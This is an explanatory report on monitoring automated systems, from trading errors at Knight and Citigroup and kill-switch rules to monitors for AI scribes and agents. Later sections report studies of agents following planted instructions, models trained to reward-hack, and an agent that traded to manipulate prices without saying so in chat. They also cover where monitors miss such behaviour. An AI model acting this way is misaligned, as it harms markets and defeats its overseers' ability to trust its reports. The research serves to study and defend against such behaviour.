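Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each takes 24 minutes, longer than the mistaken order was live. There was only one mistake, but the software raised at least one warning for nearly every affected stock. A single line reporting $444 billion of orders from one trader would have been far more useful. Better grouping may not have been enough, though, since the covering desk's screen did show that its 284 alerts came from one desk and one trader, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

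Alerts also need an order of priority. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Citigroup's monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. They split the purchase order and resubmitted two million shares of it, but did not see the alert about the sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price. When it fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

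When one click can dismiss 646 warnings, adding another warning gives almost no protection. Traders also get used to dismissing frequent warnings. Suppose a desk sees 40 warning boxes a day and makes one serious error every two years, or about 500 trading days. Only one box in 20,000 then matters, and a trader who always clicks "override" is almost always right. A firm could instead reserve warnings for rare cases and require a response that traders can't give out of habit, such as typing the order's total value or getting a colleague's approval.

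For extreme orders, a hard block is safer than any warning. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a block that cancelled any basket of shares above a set total, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block, which the FCA concluded would have stopped the whole order. Knight similarly had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for SMARS.

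Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised the limit to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistaken order. The control suspended eight orders at 15%, but it would have suspended more at 5% and reduced the sales.

It was also unclear at both firms who should act. Citigroup relied on a general understanding that a covering desk took over when the usual desk was unstaffed, but the covering desk did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of the firm's own orders. Stanford's hospital plans name the person who must respond to each signal. A trading firm also has to let that person stop a system without asking permission, because the loss could build up before permission is given.

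### The cost of a wrongful halt

Staff who receive an alarm can halt trading at once or check first. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss per minute if it is, t the minutes a check takes and H the cost of halting a sound system. Halting first is better when

p × L × t > (1 − p) × H

The cost rule for a single doubtful output also applies here, with L × t as the benefit of acting now. Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute on average and Citigroup about $3.5 million. Suppose a wrongful halt would have cost either firm $1 million in lost business and late orders. The table shows how probable a real fault must be for halting first to be the better choice, both for these firms and for a credit model that loses $10,000 a day.

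| System | One-minute check | Five-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Knight's router | 9% | 2% |
| Citigroup's order | 22% | 5% |
| Credit model | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a check took five minutes, Knight should have halted its router even if staff thought the alarm was 95% likely to be false. The lender should almost always investigate first.

The averages are rough, because the firms incurred some of the losses while closing unwanted positions, and nobody knows L when the alarm goes off. But a firm can limit L in advance by capping how fast a system trades. If it limits the possible loss to $100,000 a minute, the threshold for a five-minute check rises to 67%, which leaves room for human judgement. Citigroup's algorithm similarly gave the trader time to notice by selling gradually.

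When losses mount within seconds, only an automatic stop is fast enough, and it must very rarely trigger by mistake. A monitor that checks a router every second makes 23,400 checks in a 6.5-hour trading day. Limits set at three standard deviations produce about one false alarm per 370 checks, which would halt trading about 63 times a day. Much wider limits would nearly eliminate these halts and still catch a gross error almost immediately, because each check during such an error provides strong evidence of it.

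Some checks avoid the trade-off between false alarms and delay almost entirely. A router should never trade more shares than the customer ordered, so any excess is an error. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. An AI model that merely makes poor trades breaks no such rule, so detecting its decline still takes statistical monitoring and human judgement.

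Halting can itself cause losses if it leaves a transaction half finished. In the 2018 incident, the exchange's size limit worked as intended, but Citigroup ended up with a purchase and no matching sale. Automatically stopping new orders is therefore safer than automatically deciding what to do with existing positions.

### EU rules on alerts and kill switches

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets detailed rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept them when it left the EU. Several of these rules are directly relevant to the two failures.

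| Article | Requirement | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Test systems each year at twice the highest message volume of the past six months | Knight's monitoring tool lagged in heavy trading |
| 12 | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality") | This would not have reversed Knight's completed trades |
| 15 | Block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | Knight's router repeated executions without limit |
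| 16 | Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor trading in real time | Only the trader caught Citigroup's error |

Article 15 also lets firms submit an order their own controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management team has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

Article 16 requires software to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost $850,000 every five seconds. The limit applies only to the alert, and firms must then take remedial action "as soon as possible". Citigroup's 284 alerts all appeared within six seconds of the first, but the order stayed live for nearly 14 minutes.

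A firm could close this gap by having its software suspend an algorithm's new orders whenever nobody acknowledges a severe alert within 30 seconds. At its average rate of selling, Citigroup would then have sold about $60 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion. The firm would have to reserve automatic suspension for extreme alerts, or routine alerts would repeatedly stop systems that were working properly.

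Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. Circuit breakers respond to price moves, whatever the cause, so they act only after the market has moved. The European index fell just over 4% during Citigroup's error, too little to reach a 7% threshold.

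### A kill switch for faulty AI

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need guardrails that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash (Breeden, 2026). She likened these to circuit breakers and kill switches but did not propose a specific mechanism. She suggested that the Bank could explore them through the simulations of AI trading agents it is working on with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. She also said that relying on a human to oversee every action by an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic.

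CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes Breeden's speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. In January, MPs had criticised that position as a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

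The urgency of this depends on how much AI agents trade. CNA cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure covers every kind of task. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

A-Team Insight, discussing a proposed UK power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, points out that an application spread over several data centres and suppliers may keep running when one site closes. This is less of a problem in trading, because an exchange or broker can block a model's orders wherever the model runs.

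Deciding whose orders to block is harder. Breeden is concerned that many agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger. Suppose 50 firms' agents each sell $30 million of shares within a few minutes. No single sale would look unusual, and each firm's monitor might report normal behaviour, yet together they would sell $1.5 billion, slightly more than Citigroup did by mistake. The agents might also be right to sell, if the trigger was genuine bad news. An authority that blocked only AI orders would need to know which orders came from AI, and exchanges would need that information before the crisis began.

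Blocking all AI agents could also make a fall in prices worse by removing buyers along with sellers. The more liquidity (the ready supply of buyers and sellers) the agents provide, the more harm a mistaken halt would do. However, Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, sees the agents themselves as a threat to liquidity.

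There is a stronger case for strict order limits and a rehearsed shutdown at each firm, because a firm can trace its own orders and knows what they were meant to do. On 2 May 2022, an official watching only European share prices would have known less than Citigroup's covering desk, which was still searching the newswires for an explanation despite having 284 alerts on its screen.

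## Monitoring language models and AI agents

Knight's router should never have traded more shares than its customers ordered, so a monitor could have compared the number of shares traded with the number ordered. A language model's outputs can rarely be checked so simply. Two doctors writing up the same consultation will produce different notes, and both can be acceptable, so a monitor can't treat every difference from a reference note as an error.

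Measuring how much wording two notes share doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how much text has changed, whatever the change means for the patient. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted errors one at a time in a public set of 40 clinical notes. They work for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Swapping the patient's sex lowered a standard measure of shared words by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving a line of the treatment plan into the patient's history didn't lower it at all. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081.

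Clinicians who compared the reference notes with consultation transcripts found an unsupported statement in 32 of the 40 notes and a missing fact in every one.

Expected behaviour is also hard to define for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools. A bank's agent might check a customer's identity, value some collateral and transfer money. Each action may be allowed, yet the run is faulty if the transfer comes before the identity check. Many other sequences would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all. Monitors therefore test narrower properties, such as whether a model still answers as it used to, whether its statements match the records, or whether its actions follow certain rules.

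### Replaying stored prompts

Stanford reruns its stored prompts when a supplier changes a language model, but this works only if Stanford knows about the change. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three* and could not get a version identifier for any of them. A hospital using such a product would have to rerun its prompts on a fixed schedule.

The hospital also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose 5% of answers change in meaning between two runs on the same day, and an update would raise that share to 12%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital needs about 82 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the update. Comparing exact wording would be much less useful, because the wording of many answers would differ between runs even without an update.

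Agents can vary far more between runs, since an early choice affects everything that follows. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) put language models in a simulated trading job where another bank asked them to help manipulate prices. One model, Ministral 3 14B, ran five times with identical inputs. In three runs it never traded as asked, and in the other two it did so for 50% and 83% of the requests. If two runs in five is typical, a single replay would miss this behaviour 60% of the time, and five replays would miss it 8% of the time.

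Replay tests only the stored prompts. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of tests could cover everything clinicians might ask Stanford's chat tool, so the hospital also sorts the tool's logs by task and checks the most common tasks. Replay also can't detect a change in patients or users, because it keeps the inputs fixed. A changed answer may be an improvement, so somebody has to read the answers that differ.

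A monitor that is itself a language model also needs monitoring. Gupta and colleagues built their checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried some on other models. One check, for misuse of the phrase "history of", flagged 57% of clean notes when it ran on a Qwen model. Another, for invented examination findings, detected none of the planted cases on either Qwen or GPT-4.1. If a supplier replaced the monitor's model without notice, the hospital might think its scribe had changed. Replaying notes with known errors through the monitor would show that the monitor had changed instead.

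### Checking statements against the source

Replay shows whether answers have changed, but not whether they are true. To test that, a monitor can split a text into individual claims and check each one against the source. Stanford does this for summaries of patient records, using a 10% sample of sessions with its chat tool. It counts a claim with no support in the record as a hallucination, and one that contradicts the record as an inaccuracy, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Between September and December 2025, Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary.

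At these rates, an alarm that goes off whenever a summary contains an error would be almost useless, because about 90% of summaries would have at least one if errors fell at random. Suki's monitor had this problem in live use. Gupta and colleagues ran it on 1,446 notes that clinicians had rated, and it reported at least one hallucination in 86% and at least one omission in 97%. Dividing the number of errors by the note's length worked slightly better. Notes with higher error rates tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15. The monitor counted about 21% of the facts discussed as missing even from notes with the top rating.

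Many of these findings may be false alarms, but the true number is hard to establish. In the public set of 40 notes, clinicians first labelled every sentence without seeing the monitor's results. The monitor flagged 86% of the hallucinations they identified, but only 21% of its flags matched their labels. A clinician then reviewed each disagreement, and the number of confirmed hallucinations among the 1,878 sentences rose from 44 to 102. Some apparent false alarms were therefore errors the clinicians had missed. However, the reviewer could see the monitor's results and may have deferred to them.

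Testing a monitor on planted errors can make it look better than it is. Across 11 kinds of planted error, Suki's checks found a median of 95% of the errors. When Gupta and colleagues compared the checks for misplaced content with clinicians' complaints about live notes, only 24% of the flags were correct and the checks found 13% of the problems. They explain that clinicians often complain about something less clear-cut than a single sentence in the wrong section.

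The results also depend on the monitor's instructions. In their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to propose possible errors in 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute them under a strict instruction, and Claude was the harsher reviewer. The surviving errors affected 31.3% of the notes and included physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone consultations. Two clinicians checked 33 of the surviving findings and upheld 32. But when the team replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors that a reviewer accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

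A hospital that rewrites its monitor's prompt could therefore see a large jump in reported errors even if the scribe hasn't changed. It should run the old and new prompts side by side for a while, or start a new reference period. The census used recorded and scripted consultations, so its rates may not match those in a working clinic.

### Finding what a note leaves out

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because they leave no text to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. They asked a language model to score both notes in each pair and counted how often it gave the flawed one the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of this judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when it was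 an omission.

Rewording the question and taking several votes did not make the judges useful for single notes. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more than asking generally whether anything was missing. A version with separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in one request detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

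Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes leave out an important fact.

| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 49 | 151 | 22 | 69% |
| One request | 74 | 126 | 50 | 60% |

The single request was cheaper than the slower method and found 25 more omissions, but it raised 28 more false alarms. It is the better choice if catching an omission is worth at least 1.2 unnecessary checks, which seems likely for a missing drug allergy. However, its flags are less informative, because only the slower method names the missing fact and rates how serious the loss is. Neither method's threshold worked on notes from commercial scribes without recalibration, and both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of a note appeared elsewhere in it.

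People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that, for one consultation in 20, doctors write or dictate a short note before reading the AI's version, then compare the two. A doctor with 80 consultations a week would check four notes a week and take nearly two years to complete the 390 checks needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. Thirty such doctors pooling their results would need just over three weeks.

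### Clinicians' corrections and ratings

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician to correct a draft before signing it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* measured how well this worked at 16 clinics in Kenya, where a model commented on clinicians' notes during 2024. Doctors who later reviewed 1,469 records found hallucinations in 3.4% and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation, so the clinicians had kept out fewer than half.

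A monitor that counted clinicians' edits would mislead in such a clinic. The staff left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, even though the model's advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time. Unchanged notes could mean that the advice was unnecessary, or that staff ignored it or didn't read it.

User ratings can miss a decline in the quality of a model's answers. Stanford's chat tool lets users give each answer a thumbs up or down, but *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) found ratings for only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Nurses rated answers often, while residents used the tool a lot but seldom rated it, so the ratings might hardly change if residents began to get worse answers. Users can also reject a correct answer because of its style, or accept a wrong one because it looks plausible.

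Unell and colleagues used these ratings to predict, before the model answered a question, whether its answer would be rejected. Their classifier used the question's content, the department, the user's role and the choice of language model. Over 19 weeks it achieved an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for a classifier that used only the question. At a strict threshold, 88% of its predicted rejections were correct. The hospital could use these predictions to decide which answers to check first, although a rejected answer is not necessarily wrong.

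Trained reviewers can supply better labels for a sample. In one pilot, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that didn't belong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the survey they used, which also covered how much harm each error could cause. Such reviews are hard to do at scale. Shah Lab reports more than 150,000 sessions with Stanford's chat tool by July 2026. Reviewing a tenth of them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 2,500 hours.

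### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone notices it, so a monitor may need to check each action before it happens. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for financial agents. Whenever the agent proposes to use a tool, the monitor calculates five signals, each of which is zero if it detects nothing.

| Signal | What raises it | Score |
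|---|---|---|
| Permission | The power of the tool, from reading data to overriding a control | 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80 |
| Dangerous setting | A value on a list of forbidden ones | 0.85 |
| Unusual details | For example, a large amount | Up to 0.70 |
| Earlier findings | Warning signs or discrepancies in the data retrieved so far | Up to 0.70 |
| Order of actions | For example, a critical change to a record without prior verification (0.60) | Up to 0.60 |

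The highest signal becomes the action's score:

score = max(H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄, H₅)

Suppose the agent uses a medium-permission tool (0.55) to change a critical record without verifying it first (0.60), and the other three signals are zero. The action scores 0.60. Averaging the five signals would give only 0.23, so the three zeros would hide the problem.

Taking the highest signal also has a drawback. The score would still be 0.55 if the agent had verified the record, and with a tool in the top permission tier it would be 0.80 whether or not the agent had verified anything. The researchers chose the values by hand rather than estimating them from past losses.

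FinHarness again takes the higher of this score and one for the user's request, then adds up the resulting scores for the last five steps. If the total is above 1.0, a stronger language model judges the proposed action; otherwise, a cheaper one does. In one example, five steps that each scored only 0.22 brought the total to 1.10. Like a CUSUM chart, the running total can combine weak evidence from several steps, but it has no negative weights for reassuring evidence, so four routine steps at 0.30 each would also exceed the limit.

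In the tests, the stronger model judged 19.8% of steps in attacks and 20.3% of steps in harmless cases, so the total did not separate attacks from ordinary work. It mostly reflected how powerful the tools were, which is still a sensible basis for deciding how closely to monitor.

The judge can approve an action, block it or mark it as uncertain. For uncertain actions, FinHarness gives the warning signs to the agent, which can then refuse, change its plan or ask a person. Jia and colleagues tried this on 107 attacks and 107 harmless requests in a simulated financial setting. Some of the alternatives they tested appear below.

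| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the agent's instructions | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Stronger judge at every step, without FinHarness | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, with its alarms as advice | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| LlamaFirewall, with its alarms as blocks | 5.6% | 26.2% |

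FinHarness reduced the number of successful attacks from 41 to 16 and approved two fewer harmless requests. It blocked 26 attacks, while the agent refused 32 others and referred 22 to a person. However, the difference between FinHarness and the stronger judge alone could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was using the stronger model for only a fifth of the steps.

The approval rates don't reliably show how much a monitor would disrupt a working bank. Even without FinHarness, the agent approved only 44 of the 107 harmless requests, and a monitor might interfere more often with an agent that usually completed its work. Jia and colleagues also ran each case only once, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a model much weaker than current ones.

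The two LlamaFirewall rows come from the same recorded alarms. Treating the alarms as blocks instead of advice stopped most of the attacks but nearly halved the approvals. A monitor's test results therefore depend on the response to its alarms as well as their accuracy.

FinHarness flagged 53 attacks and three harmless requests before the agent took any action. Nearly 95% of these warnings were correct, but half of the test cases were attacks. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct. A warning is a good reason to check a request more closely, but a bank could not block every request that triggered one.

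### False alarms over a long run

An agent that takes 50 steps gives its monitor 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of one, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in the run is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 39%

A bank with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have to deal with about 390 flagged runs. To keep flagged runs to 5% of these, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 1,000.

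Steps in the same run are rarely independent. An unusual document may set off an alarm every time the agent refers to it, so false alarms may be concentrated in a few runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that the false-alarm rate per step therefore does not determine the rate per run. If 1% of steps raise a false alarm and each run has 50 steps, anywhere from 1% to 50% of runs could have at least one false alarm.

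The bank can avoid this uncertainty by setting the threshold on whole runs. It records the highest score in each of many harmless runs and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future harmless runs will cause a false alarm, it needs at least 59 independent harmless runs, counting all the steps in a run as one. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance that all 59 would stay below the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A limit of 1% would require 299 runs.

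Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one test, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and counting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have made it look accurate when it had detected nothing.

False alarms accumulate across several checks on one text, as they do across several steps. Gupta and colleagues compared three narrow questions about misplaced content with one broad question, using equally detailed instructions. On clean notes, the narrow questions had an average false-alarm rate of 18% each, but at least one of the three raised a false alarm on 47% of the notes, compared with 38% for the broad question. The broad question was better for choosing which notes to read, while the narrow ones were better for showing what was wrong with them.

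A long run can also give a monitor more chances to detect a real fault. A monitor that catches 20% of bad steps has a 67% chance of catching at least one of five independent bad steps, but this helps little if the first is an irreversible transfer.

### Reading the model's activations

Another type of monitor uses a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from recorded activations what the model will do next. The probe adds little computing time and can give a warning before the agent acts. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models do not usually give their customers.

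Gao tested whether such probes could support real alarms. The table shows the share of target cases caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% or 10% of harmless cases. The first two monitors combined activations with other information, and the last two used activations alone. A planted instruction is a command hidden in data that the agent retrieves.

| What the monitor predicted | AUC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | Actual false alarms at the 10% setting |
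|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| The agent will follow a planted instruction (last activation) | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| The agent will follow a planted instruction (average activation) | 0.92 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The last monitor had an AUC of 0.92, measured on single attempts, but caught none of the 38 target cases at the 5% setting. This can happen because AUC compares every harmful case with every harmless one, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. For example, if 10 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 90 score below every harmful case, the AUC is 0.90. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms must be higher than every harmful case's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

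The third monitor also had a false alarm rate of 18.7% in the test, although its threshold should have limited the rate to 10%. Gao calculated that chance would produce an excess this large less than 0.2% of the time, so the harmless cases in the test probably differed from those used to set the threshold. False alarms could exceed the limit for the same reason whenever a bank gives its agent a new kind of work.

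Activations can still be useful despite Gao's results. For high-stakes requests, adding them to a text classifier raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. The test with planted instructions used one small model and treated ten attempts at a task as a single case, so its rates would not apply directly to an agent that tries each task once.

Activations may also reveal a tendency without showing when the model will act on it. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained models to cheat by pursuing a score instead of the intended task, then placed the models in a text-based game with opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation scores caught 19.7% of the bad actions that followed, about the same as random selection. Adding the model's uncertainty and details of the situation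 raised the share caught to 30.6%.

Activations did much better on explicit cheating alone, detecting 67.9% of it. But the model with the highest average activation score did not cheat the most. A model can only choose an easy grader when the game offers one. A monitor for a payments agent would similarly need to take into account whether the agent has access to a tool that can move money, as well as its activations.

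### When words and trades disagree

Margolin's trading simulation shows what a monitor can miss if it reads only an agent's messages. The main agent, Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, played a bank's silver trader. The simulation used chats quoted in a lawsuit over silver prices. Another bank asked the agent to help push the price to levels that would trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which buy or sell automatically at a set price. Margolin recorded the agent's replies and its trades. The manuscript, last updated on 4 November 2026, describes the work as in progress.

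In the main experiment, the other bank made the same requests in five ways. Some versions stressed possible losses or gains, and some also made the agent personally responsible for the result.

| Wording of the requests | Requests | Agreed in chat | Traded as asked | Traded as asked without agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Losses | 60 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Gains | 60 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
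| Losses, with blame | 60 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Gains, with credit | 60 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 300 | 33 | 55 | 53 |

A monitor that flagged every agreement in the chat would have raised 33 alarms and caught two of the 55 trades. The other 31 alarms would not all have been mistakes, since a bank would want to know that a trader had agreed to manipulate a price even if no trade followed. But agreement in the chat hardly helped to predict the trades. Similarly, across all the experiments, the agent agreed in 7% of the cases in which it traded as asked and 10% of those in which it did not.

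Asking the agent for its own view would not have helped either. Margolin asked the model whether each of the 300 requests amounted to market manipulation. The average probability of a "yes" was 16.2% where the agent had traded as asked and 15.7% where it had declined. The agent's unprompted comments were more revealing. It named the misconduct in 52 of the 245 cases where it declined and in none of the 55 where it traded. The absence of such a comment was still weak evidence of a problem, because the agent also made none in most of the cases where it declined.

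A probe did better, predicting the trades with an AUC of 0.93 from activations just before each reply. Most of the predictive information was also available to a simpler monitor, since the wording of the request, its date and the agent's earlier behaviour gave an AUC of 0.90 without activations. Among requests on the same date, the probe scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 without activations. The activations therefore improved prediction, but Margolin did not test whether the probe could tell misconduct from legitimate trading.

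Comparing each order with the messages before it would be more direct. This check would have caught all 55 trades, because Margolin counted them by whether the agent traded in the direction requested. It would also flag a trader who had an honest reason to sell just after somebody asked for a sale, so a person would still have to examine the client orders, the agent's position and the rest of the conversation to judge whether the agent meant to collude.

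AI companies have begun to use models to monitor AI actions and conversations. Margolin describes OpenAI's Auto-review, in which a second agent approves actions that would reach beyond a restricted environment. Margolin also describes an Anthropic method in which Claude checks each conversation for misuse right after replying. Anthropic's researchers say this method is not yet a reliable monitor of Claude's own conduct.

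US regulators' 2026 guidance on models excludes agents, so banks have to choose their own controls for them. A bank could begin by storing an agent's messages, tool calls and orders together, with synchronised timestamps and the model version. If it stored messages and trades in separate systems, a reviewer might find the 33 agreements but not connect the other bank's requests with the 53 trades that the agent made without agreeing to anything.
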